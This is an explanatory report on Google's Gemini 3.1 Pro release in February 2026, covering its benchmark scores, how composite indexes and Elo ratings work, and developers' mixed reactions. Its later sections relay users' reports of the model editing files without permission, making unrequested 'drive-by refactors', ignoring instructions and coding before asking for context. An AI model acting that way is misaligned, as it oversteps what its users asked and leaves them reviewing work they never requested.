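# Gemini 3.1 Pro: high benchmark scores and a cool reception from users

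## What did Google release in February 2026, and what was the complaint?

On 19 February 2026, Google released a public preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model developed by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The model takes in text and other material and writes a reply. It ranked first on several of the tests the industry uses to compare models, but many of the experienced users who tried it in the first weeks were unimpressed and kept using competing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

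Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page in the research group's running comparison of models, lists the model as 3rd of 161 at its release and 38th of 240 by November 2026.

### The model, its price and where people could use it

Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, which *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) had presented three months earlier, on 18 November, as the company's most intelligent model. Google has not made public how much changed between the two. A model card is a developer's account of what a model can do and where it falls short. The card for the new model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026), refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data and known limitations.

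The model accepts text, images, audio, video and whole code repositories, and it replies in text. It can take into account up to 1,048,576 tokens at one time, a limit called its context window. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A single reply can be up to 65,536 tokens long.

Google charges the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. For prompts longer than 200,000 tokens, the prices are $4 and $18. A customer who sends a 10,000-token document and receives 2,000 tokens pays 4.4 cents. The same exchange costs 10 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic charges $5 and $25. List prices can mislead, because customers also pay for the tokens a model generates while reasoning, and some models generate far more of those than others. Gemini was still cheaper when the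 testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its full set of tests, which cost $892 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,486 on Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Ordinary users could use the model in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Paying subscribers also got it in NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about their own documents. Developers could use it in AI Studio, a browser-based development tool; Gemini CLI, a terminal program; Android Studio; and Antigravity, a platform on which AI agents write software. Companies could use it through Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud service, and Gemini Enterprise. There was no free tier for developers who called the model from their own programs.

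Some users had trouble on the first day. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a note on his software weblog, Simon Willison (2026) reported waiting 104 seconds for a reply to "hi" and getting error messages about high demand. He attributed the problems to the launch.

Google called the release a preview. According to its documentation, customers can build finished products on a preview model and are billed for using it, but Google may set tighter limits on how often they can call it and promises only two weeks' notice before withdrawing it. On 26 February Google announced that it would shut down the preview of the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 9 March, eleven days later. A customer objected on the company's forum, in the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), that this was less than the promised notice. After the shutdown, Google redirected requests for the old model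 to the new one. At launch Google had said that it would make 3.1 Pro generally available "soon", but its list of models still classed it as a preview in the middle of the year.

A week earlier, Google had released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computation on each question and is meant for hard problems in science, mathematics and engineering. When Google announced the upgrade in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, outsiders thought it was a more elaborate way of running Gemini 3 Pro, but it turned out to run on 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, while 3.1 Pro without it scored 77.1% at $0.96. Only subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, and a selected group of researchers and companies could use Deep Think, so most of the people who reported on Gemini 3.1 Pro were describing the ordinary model.

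### What Google said it was for

Google pitched the model at "tasks where a simple answer isn't enough" in its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The only score it quoted was 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. It also showed four visual demonstrations made by the model, each of which a viewer can judge in a few seconds: animated illustrations written in code, so that they stay sharp at any size; a dashboard that follows the International Space Station's orbit using a public data feed; a 3D flock of starlings that a viewer steers with hand movements, with music that changes as the birds move; and a personal website in the mood of *Wuthering Heights*.

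On the documentation page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, Google told developers that the model was optimised for software engineering and for work that needs precise use of tools and "reliable multi-step execution". In the model card, Google listed agentic performance and advanced coding first among the uses for which it thought the model particularly well suited. It was more guarded in the launch post, where it named "ambitious agentic workflows" as an area in which it wanted to make further progress before the preview ended. Developers who later complained about long coding jobs were therefore judging the model on something Google had advertised but had also said was unfinished.

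### The competition that month

On launch day, Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, wrote that Google had to release something because it was falling seriously behind now that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were out.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, on 5 February, stressing that it planned more carefully than its predecessor and could work for longer on tasks with many steps. Opus 4.6 led Artificial Analysis's ranking until Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook it two weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's cheaper model, was even newer. OpenAI's general-purpose model was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the most capable agentic coding model to date, suited to long-running jobs that a person can steer as they run.

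Anthropic and OpenAI were both promoting their models' ability to work on long tasks in the same month that Google emphasized puzzles and animations. A developer already using Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex on a large project had little reason to switch to a model whose best-known score came from short logic problems.

### How people compare models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In ARC-AGI-2, for example, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Every model gets the same puzzles, so their scores can be compared. Google published scores of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6.

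No single benchmark covers everything people want from a model, so several organisations average many benchmarks into one score, called a composite index. The best known, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, combined ten benchmarks in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) ranked the new model first overall, four points ahead of Opus 4.6, and first on six of the ten benchmarks. The average hides that it trailed on others. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI, which averages a different set, ranked the same model third at the same date.

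Many benchmarks give a model one prompt and allow one reply, with no chance to correct it. Willison's informal test does the same, asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 324 seconds to draw a pelican in a baseball cap, with a fish in the bicycle's basket, and Willison liked it.

An agentic task takes many steps. If a developer asks a model to find out why a program crashes and fix it, the model has to open files, form a guess, change some code, run the program, read the error message and try again, perhaps fifty times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent is harder to evaluate than a model that only answers, because it calls tools, changes the state of its environment and adapts to intermediate results. A wrong edit at step five can spoil all the work after it. A model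 can also finish the job and still annoy its user by changing files that nobody asked it to touch.

A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, which Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines as the software that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and decides when to stop. Gemini CLI is a harness, as are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which those companies build closely around their own models. The choice of harness can change a benchmark score considerably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests jobs done by typing commands into a computer's terminal, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% in Google's table with a harness called Terminus-2 and 77.3% with OpenAI's own. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% with Terminus-2, which is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. Similarly, when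 users dislike Gemini in Gemini CLI, the cause may be the harness rather than the model.

Some comparisons produce no percentage at all, only a winner and a loser. To turn a pile of such results into a ranking, testers borrow the Elo score from chess. Each model has a rating that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and the gap between two ratings implies how often the stronger one should win. With the usual scale, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a share of

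1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its contests. GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work such as financial and legal tasks, uses ratings of this kind. Opus 4.6 had 1,606 on it and GPT-5.2 had 1,462. The gap of 144 points means that Opus should win about 70% of the time, and a gap of zero would mean an even contest. A rating means nothing except in relation to the other ratings in the same pool, so an Elo score from one test says nothing about an Elo score from another.

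The public can also compare models. On the website Arena, a visitor types a request, receives two answers from models whose names are hidden, and picks the better one. This blind preference vote removes the influence of brand loyalty, which matters a good deal when the complaint is that something "is a Gemini model". Soon after launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro was seventh in Arena's coding ranking while it led Artificial Analysis's index. However, voters see only the two answers, so they cannot tell how either model would behave over an afternoon's work.

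### "It's a Gemini model"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, took some weeks to get round to reviewing the model, and titled his review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. He reported that most people he knew tried it briefly and had the same reaction, "It's a Gemini model", and that given the alternatives, "that was that".

The phrase implies that Gemini models share a character that regular users recognise quickly and that a better score does not change. A reader who claimed to be a big fan of Google in general described this character in a comment under the review, writing that the models so far had been "a perfect example of how benchmarks don't reflect real world usage".

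This is weak evidence by itself. Mowshowitz was reporting the impressions of his own circle, people who follow AI closely and mostly had a favourite model already, and he said the trials were brief. He also acknowledged that the model had "its charms", and some of the users he quoted liked it very much. But the scores were real too, and several came from organisations with no stake in Google's success. The puzzle is why so many experienced users had no wish to switch to a model that led so many tests.

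## What did the benchmarks show, and where did the model trail?

Google's results table for the launch has 19 rows with a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model was first on ten of them, tied for first on three, and trailed at least one other model on the remaining six. Mowshowitz gave Google credit for printing the results on which Opus 4.6 came out ahead. The scores date from February 2026, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. These are the main ones:

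| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.1% | 31.1% | 68.8% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and code | 51.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 harness | 68.5% | 56.9% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 54.0% |
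| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6% | 76.2% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 43.3% | – | – | 55.6% |
| APEX-Agents | 33.5% | 18.4% | 29.8% | – | 23.0% |
| BrowseComp | 85.9% | 59.2% | 84.0% | 74.7% | 65.8% |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1317 | 1195 | 1606 | 1633 | 1462 |

Where Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed another model, the gap was usually small. On SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 0.2 percentage points below Opus 4.6. The gap was much larger on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, where it scored 316 rating points below Sonnet 4.6.

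### Puzzles and exam questions

The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 46 points in three months, the largest gain of any percentage score in Google's table. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed the result on its "semi-private" set of unpublished puzzles. It also reported 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version, at $0.52 a puzzle. The price matters because a model can often score higher by computing for longer, which costs more. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Opus 4.6 at its high setting, one step below the maximum, solved 69.2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $3.47 each, while Gemini solved more of them at $0.96 each. A jump this large also raises the suspicion that Google trained for the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

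Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that specialists in many fields wrote to be hard for AI models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools, a record for that setting. When the models could search the web and run code, Opus 4.6 scored higher, with 53.1% to Gemini's 51.4%.

The two Gemini models gained the least from having tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 7.0 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 8.3, while GPT-5.2 improved by 11.0, Opus 4.6 by 13.1 and Sonnet 4.6 by 15.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have gained less because it already knew more and had less to look up, but that does not explain Gemini 3 Pro, which started below Opus 4.6 and still gained less. At least on this exam, Google's models seem to have been better at answering unaided than at using tools.

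GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.2 on it by 1.9 points, or about four questions. All five models in the table scored between 89.9% and 94.3%, so the test was no longer much help to a buyer choosing among them.

On MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about charts, diagrams and other images, Google reported 80.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.0% for its predecessor, a gap too small to rank the two models by. Artificial Analysis ran the same test and ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, ahead of its predecessor.

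MRCR v2 hides eight similar passages in a long text and checks whether the model can retrieve the right one. With about 128,000 tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9%, level with Sonnet 4.6 and up from 77.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a million tokens, it scored 26.3%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Google listed the other companies' models as not supporting that length. Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore accept a million tokens, but could not reliably find a particular passage in them.

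### Coding and tasks with many steps

SWE-Bench Verified gives a model a real bug report or request from an open-source software project, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the 0.2-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is one problem. Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of the three, was only five problems behind Gemini. SWE-Bench Pro is similar, but its tasks are harder and more varied. GPT-5.3-Codex led that benchmark with 56.8%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 55.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.2%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 43.3%, so Google had closed most of its gap with the leader.

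The model did much better on competition programming, where each problem is short and self-contained. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which draws its problems from programming contests, its rating was 2887, compared with 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz pointed out that the comparison largely left out the strongest competitors for coding, Opus and Codex.

Gemini also did well on some benchmarks in the table that require many steps, so task length alone does not explain where it trailed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires many commands and corrections, and Gemini led it when every model used the same harness. (GPT-5.3-Codex did better in OpenAI's own harness.) On BrowseComp, which requires a model to find obscure facts across the web, often through many searches, Gemini rose from 59.2% to 85.9% and passed Opus 4.6. It also led MCP Atlas, which requires a model to complete a job by calling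 several outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Gemini scored 69.2%, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 in second place at 61.3%.

τ²-Bench tests how well a model acts as a customer service agent. Gemini tied with Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecoms version and came third on the retail version with 90.8%, about a point behind the two Claude models.

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models. The benchmark's tasks resemble assignments for a junior employee at an investment bank, a consultancy or a law firm. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first overall, completing 33.5% of them, ahead of Opus 4.6 and nearly twice its predecessor's 18.4%. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Mercor said the model had completed five tasks that no model had completed before. Gemini 3.1 Pro led in banking and consulting, while Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper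 Google model, stayed slightly ahead in law.

The safety section of Google DeepMind's model card includes another set of agentic results. Google's testers ran the model in Deep Think mode on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks. It averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. In separate tests of whether the model understands its own situation, it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but was inconsistent on others.

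### Two composite indexes, two rankings

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was the main support for the claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model available. VentureBeat described its make-up when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, the one in use that February. The ten tests fall into four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability), each of which counts for 25%. To make the tests harder to max out, Artificial Analysis had dropped three on which the top models were close to full marks. Deeplearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* explains what each of the ten involves:

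| Test | What the model has to do | Was Gemini 3.1 Pro first? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams | No |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a customer's technical problem | No |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Write code and process data from a command line | Yes, with 54% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | Yes, with 59% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer specialists' questions in many fields | Yes |
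| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes |
| CritPt | Solve unpublished research problems in physics | Yes, with 18% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline when unsure | Yes |
| AA-LCR | Reason about long texts | No |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | No |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's most impressive result was perhaps its 18% on CritPt, double its predecessor's score and five points above the next-best model's. More than 50 physicists wrote the benchmark's 71 problems. Each is about as demanding as a graduate student's first project, and the answers are hard to guess.

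Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The bar chart in The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* shows Opus 4.6 at 53, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at 51, and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, at 50. Artificial Analysis estimates that repeating its tests would move a score by less than one point either way, so variation between runs doesn't explain the four-point lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 57 million tokens on the full set of tests, only 2% more than Gemini 3 Pro. Running the tests cost $892, compared with $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $547 for GLM-5.

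Four points is still a modest lead. On Epoch AI's index, which uses a different scale, GPT-5.2 scores 157 and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 score 156, nearly a three-way tie. Epoch AI also lists tests on which Gemini was clearly behind. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Gemini solved 27% and GPT-5.2 solved 46%. On chess puzzles, Gemini solved 51%, GPT-5.2 60% and Opus 4.6 21%.

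Gemini came out ahead on other outside tests, several of which Mowshowitz collected. Among these, it led Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points on LiveBench, another composite, and came first on ZeroBench, a test of difficult questions about images. Together, the averages suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three best models in the world in February, though not all of them put it first.

### What a 50% hallucination rate means

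Artificial Analysis listed fewer hallucinations among the new model's biggest improvements. A hallucination here is a confident wrong answer to a question the model should have declined. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. Scores range from −100 to 100.

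Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 50%. That rate covers only the 47% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, and it is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to 23.5% of all the questions and declined another 23.5%.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the remaining questions instead of declining to answer. It therefore answered about 40% of all the questions incorrectly and declined only about 6%.

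The published totals support this reading. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives 13.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 29.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17 points higher. The article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which cannot be right, because 54% correct and 88% wrong would add up to 142%.

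Gemini 3.1 Pro was one percentage point less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was better at declining to answer when it didn't have the right answer. About 31% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 43% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a large improvement for someone relying on them. (These are hard questions, and the error rate in everyday use would be lower.) But its hallucination rate of 50% only brought Google level with its competitors. Some of their older models already had similar rates, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (48%) and GPT-5.1 (51%).

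The change also helped Google's position in the composite index, where the hallucination rate alone had a weight of 6.25%. The 38-point fall in that rate added about 2.4 points to the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57, up nine points from Gemini 3 Pro's 48 on the same version of the index, and more than a quarter of that rise came from the new model declining to guess more often.

### Office work: GDPval-AA

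Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst result was on GDPval-AA, the test that most resembles a job. Its tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI collection covering 44 occupations in nine industries. The model gets a command line and web access and must produce finished work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A judge then compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which.

Sonnet 4.6 had a rating of 1633 and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 1317, a gap of 316 points. If the ratings follow the usual 400-point scale, the share of comparisons that Sonnet should win is

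1 / (1 + 10^(−316/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.162) ≈ 0.86

or about 86%, counting a tie as half a win. By the same formula, Opus 4.6 would beat Gemini about 84% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 70%. GLM-5 was ahead of it too. Gemini 3.1 Pro would in turn beat Gemini 3 Pro in about two comparisons out of three, so the new model was a real improvement on a weak starting point.

The judge was itself an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro. AI judges may give higher scores to work that resembles their own, but any such bias should have helped Google here. To reduce this kind of bias, Artificial Analysis has since started using a panel of judges from three companies in AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work.

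Gemini could lose heavily to Sonnet on GDPval-AA and still lead the overall index partly because Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to percentages before averaging them. For AA-Briefcase, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2000. The same conversion turns Gemini's GDPval-AA rating of 1317 into 41% and Sonnet's 1633 into 57%, almost exactly the 40% and 57% that *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives for them. At those ratings, Sonnet would win six out of seven comparisons with Gemini, but its converted score is only about 16 points higher. The whole agents category made up a quarter of the index, so this gap could put Gemini at most four points behind overall, and its lead in physics, science and factual recall more than made up for that.

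For a buyer who wanted a model for office work, the GDPval score would have been a better guide than the index. On launch day, Latent Space listed that score among the few specific criticisms that kept coming up. Artificial Analysis later changed the index's weights, and in the version it described in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a revised GDPval-AA counted for 20%, more than any other test. Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index, so Gemini's 57 cannot be compared with the scores of models released later in the year.

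Gemini's result on GDPval-AA is hard to reconcile with its lead on APEX-Agents, which also covers professional work. The benchmarks use different grading methods. In its own version of APEX-Agents, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against a list of criteria, while the judge in GDPval-AA picks the better of two pieces. A model that includes the required facts in a report but lays it out badly could do well on APEX-Agents and poorly on GDPval-AA. This may explain Gemini's results, but it is only a guess, and the tasks also differ.

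### Blind votes on Arena

Google has often announced that a new model was already top of Arena, but it could not do so this time, as Ars Technica noted in its launch report, *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving*. In the text ranking, Opus 4.6 had 1504 points, four more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual scale, that gap means voters would prefer Opus 50.6% of the time, a difference too small for users to notice.

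The order held over the following weeks. The Japanese bank MUFG reprinted the text ranking of 8 April in *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro was third, behind two versions of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Pro was fifth, ahead of every OpenAI model. People who voted on ordinary questions liked both Gemini models, and saw much less difference between them than the jump on ARC-AGI-2 would suggest. An undated list from AI Info Trend, in *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?*, has the three leaders at 1502, 1501 and 1493 points, with 14,677 votes for Gemini. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was one point behind. With that many votes, chance alone can move a rating by five or six points, so even third place was uncertain.

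Voters were less keen on Gemini's code. Arena's coding ranking mostly covers websites and small web applications, which visitors can try out before they vote. Latent Space reported that the model ranked sixth on launch day. It later slipped to seventh, probably because Sonnet 4.6 joined the ranking on 20 February, a date given in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) and one day after Gemini joined. Opus 4.6, its predecessor Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were also ahead of Gemini.

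Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini first in coding. Its coding score combined Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode, in which a program checks whether the code works, whereas in Arena's ranking people judge what the code produces. Gemini's low Arena ranking is still a little surprising, since Google had promoted the model with attractive animations and web pages, the sort of work that Arena's voters see.

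### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, which is usually much longer than the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it demands more reliability.

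METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, eight weeks after its release. The model's 80% time horizon was 1 hour 30 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes. These figures deserve some caution because they come from Smith's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Leads METR Time Horizon, Handles 90-Minute Software Tasks*, a machine-written news item that relays an independent researcher's post. The item also reports that Gemini ranked ahead of every other model METR had tested, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That ranking applies only to the 80% level, and the confidence interval is so wide that another model could well be the true leader.

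METR's best-known estimate from that spring was a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for it. The estimate isn't directly comparable with Gemini's 90 minutes, because the 12 hours are the task length at a 50% success rate and the 90 minutes are the length at 80%. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

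Still, the result is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro could do at least some long coding tasks. On jobs that take a programmer about an hour, it seems to have been at least as dependable as its rivals. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Each has clear instructions and an automatic check for success, and needs no knowledge of an existing project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

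## What did developers report when they gave it long coding tasks?

In his review, Mowshowitz mainly quoted or paraphrased 18 users, most of them in a few sentences, and described no coding project of his own. He agreed with Google that the model was good at visual presentation, and several of the people he quoted thought it remarkably intelligent. His conclusion was "Occasionally maybe use it?" He wrote that he almost never uses his AI Ultra subscription and keeps it only because he covers AI full time.

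Many of the people who had tried the model on real software praised and criticised it in the same post. Mowshowitz filed Aldo Cortesi's report under positive feedback, although Cortesi thought the model "strictly worse" than Claude or Codex at both planning and writing code. After five hours with it in Gemini CLI, Cortesi found that it called tools and followed his prompts better than before, but still not well. He knew he was judging the model and Google's harness together. Developers can pay by the token and run the model in a different harness, he wrote, but the big companies' prices steer people towards subscriptions, so they end up evaluating the subscription.

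Eleanor Berger had to wait for Google to add capacity before she could code with the model. She then found it "definitely very smart", more agentic than earlier Geminis and better at calling tools, but thought it had weird taste in code. She wrote that she might get used to that, or that the model might not yet be competitive for coding.

### Many of the complaints were about Gemini 3 Pro

The best-known complaints come from the release-day thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The most prominent comment there, by a former Google employee with the username spankalee, is about the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. It opens with the hope that the new model "works better than 3.0 Pro". Spankalee called Gemini the most frustrating model they had used for development. They wrote that it was "stunningly good" at reasoning and generating code, but that it got stuck in loops and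 edited files in odd ways instead of using the editing tools provided. The comment is detailed and plausible, and it drew dozens of replies.

Much of the thread has the same problem, because people were posting within hours of the release and some said they had not tried the new model yet. This affects some of the praise too. A user called abiraja wrote that Gemini had "lately" been working pretty well in OpenCode, an open-source harness, but on release day "lately" probably refers to the older model. On the launch page at Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, a Claude user recalled that Gemini used to insert comments and rewrite code unasked, and asked whether 3.1 had improved.

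These comments are good evidence of the reputation Gemini 3.1 Pro inherited, which affected how many people bothered to test it, but they are weak evidence of how the new model behaved. The reports below are about 3.1 unless otherwise noted.

### Starting too soon and changing too much

Ben Schulz, another user Mowshowitz quoted, saw many of the same issues as in Gemini 3 Pro. The model "would just start coding rather than ask for context". A developer who asks for a new feature usually leaves something out, such as which database the project uses or which files another team owns. If the agent guesses wrong instead of taking a minute to ask, it may write several hundred lines that the developer has to throw away.

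The model can also get this information by reading the project's files, but it did not always do so. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Experiences*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, one user wrote that it seemed to use only the files attached to the request, without searching the codebase. The user called it very lazy and unsuitable for work that a developer wants to hand over and forget about. The harness may be partly responsible. According to spankalee, Gemini 3 Pro stopped to ask questions in Gemini CLI but not in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant.

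Dominik Lukes told Mowshowitz's readers that Gemini 3.1 Pro was powerful when it had to answer once, but "too wilful and headlong" to be his main model for important agentic work. He had used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on many small projects without trouble, but he did not trust Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on a large codebase without making changes nobody had requested. He did not describe a case where it had made such changes.

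Hacker News users described the model making changes they hadn't requested, though mostly as a tendency of the whole Gemini family. The user embedding-shape complained that the model makes "drive-by refactors", reorganising code near the part it was asked to change, and keeps adding code comments after being told not to. Another user, mullingitover, joked that asking it to explain what a service does leads to three minutes of silence, then 729 lines added and 522 removed. Unrequested changes are unwelcome even when they improve the code, because someone has to review every changed line.

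One developer, neya, who works mainly in the programming language Elixir, had not had this problem and was pleased that Gemini pointed out security issues and possible optimisations along the way. The new model may also be more restrained. Another developer, whose files Gemini 3.0 had edited without permission, tried 3.1 on release day and found it clearly much better at staying on task.

### Instructions, tools and file edits

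A user called typebulb told Mowshowitz that Gemini 3.1 Pro quickly solved a problem Opus 4.6 had struggled with, but then botched its code edits, ignored instructions and made bad assumptions about the context, "like a genius who struggles with office work". Andres Rosa called it disobedient, like its predecessor, but gave no example.

Botched edits are a serious fault in an agent because they can stop a model from fixing a bug it has diagnosed correctly. To change a file, the model usually has to specify the exact text to replace and its replacement. If it gets the old text slightly wrong, the harness rejects the edit. If it replaces too much, it deletes working code.

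The Cursor thread has more specific complaints about tools. One user thought Gemini was smart but unreliable at calling tools, "at least in the Cursor harness", and advised people to stay with Anthropic's models. The user said that in an editor like Cursor, a model that cannot call tools properly never gets the information it needs and then makes poor choices. Another user could not get Gemini to call tools through the Model Context Protocol, even after pointing them out, while Codex managed it.

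In a second Cursor thread, *Any tips for making Gemini 3.1 tool capable?*, a user trying the model for the first time reported that it got stuck deliberating over which tool to use and consumed a lot of tokens. The user went back to Opus. Someone replied that this was a known issue with Gemini 3.1 and mentioned another user whose session had entered an infinite loop after the task was finished.

Google seems to have known about part of the problem at launch. A Hacker News user quoted its documentation for a separate version of the model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools, which was better at prioritising a developer's own tools, such as one for viewing a file or searching the code. Google recommended it for agents that had both such tools and a command line. This suggests that the standard version too often ran a general command when the developer had supplied a specific tool. Developers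 who chose the standard model might not have known the other version existed.

Some users had trouble even with small jobs. In *Why Claude Opus 4.6 works way better than Gemini 3.1 Pro High?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one wrote that the model would fix one thing and mess up two. Another reported baffling failures with the syntax of command-line tools.

### Loops and runaway replies

An agent is stuck in a loop when it keeps repeating an action or keeps deliberating without choosing one. In *Gemini in an infinite hallucinogenic loop*, a developer asked Gemini 3.1 to make a tab's border blue and named the file to edit, but the model never finished. Someone who replied had seen the same thing a few times, mostly with Gemini Flash, and advised stopping the job and restarting it with a different model. They also called Gemini 3.1 overkill for such a simple edit.

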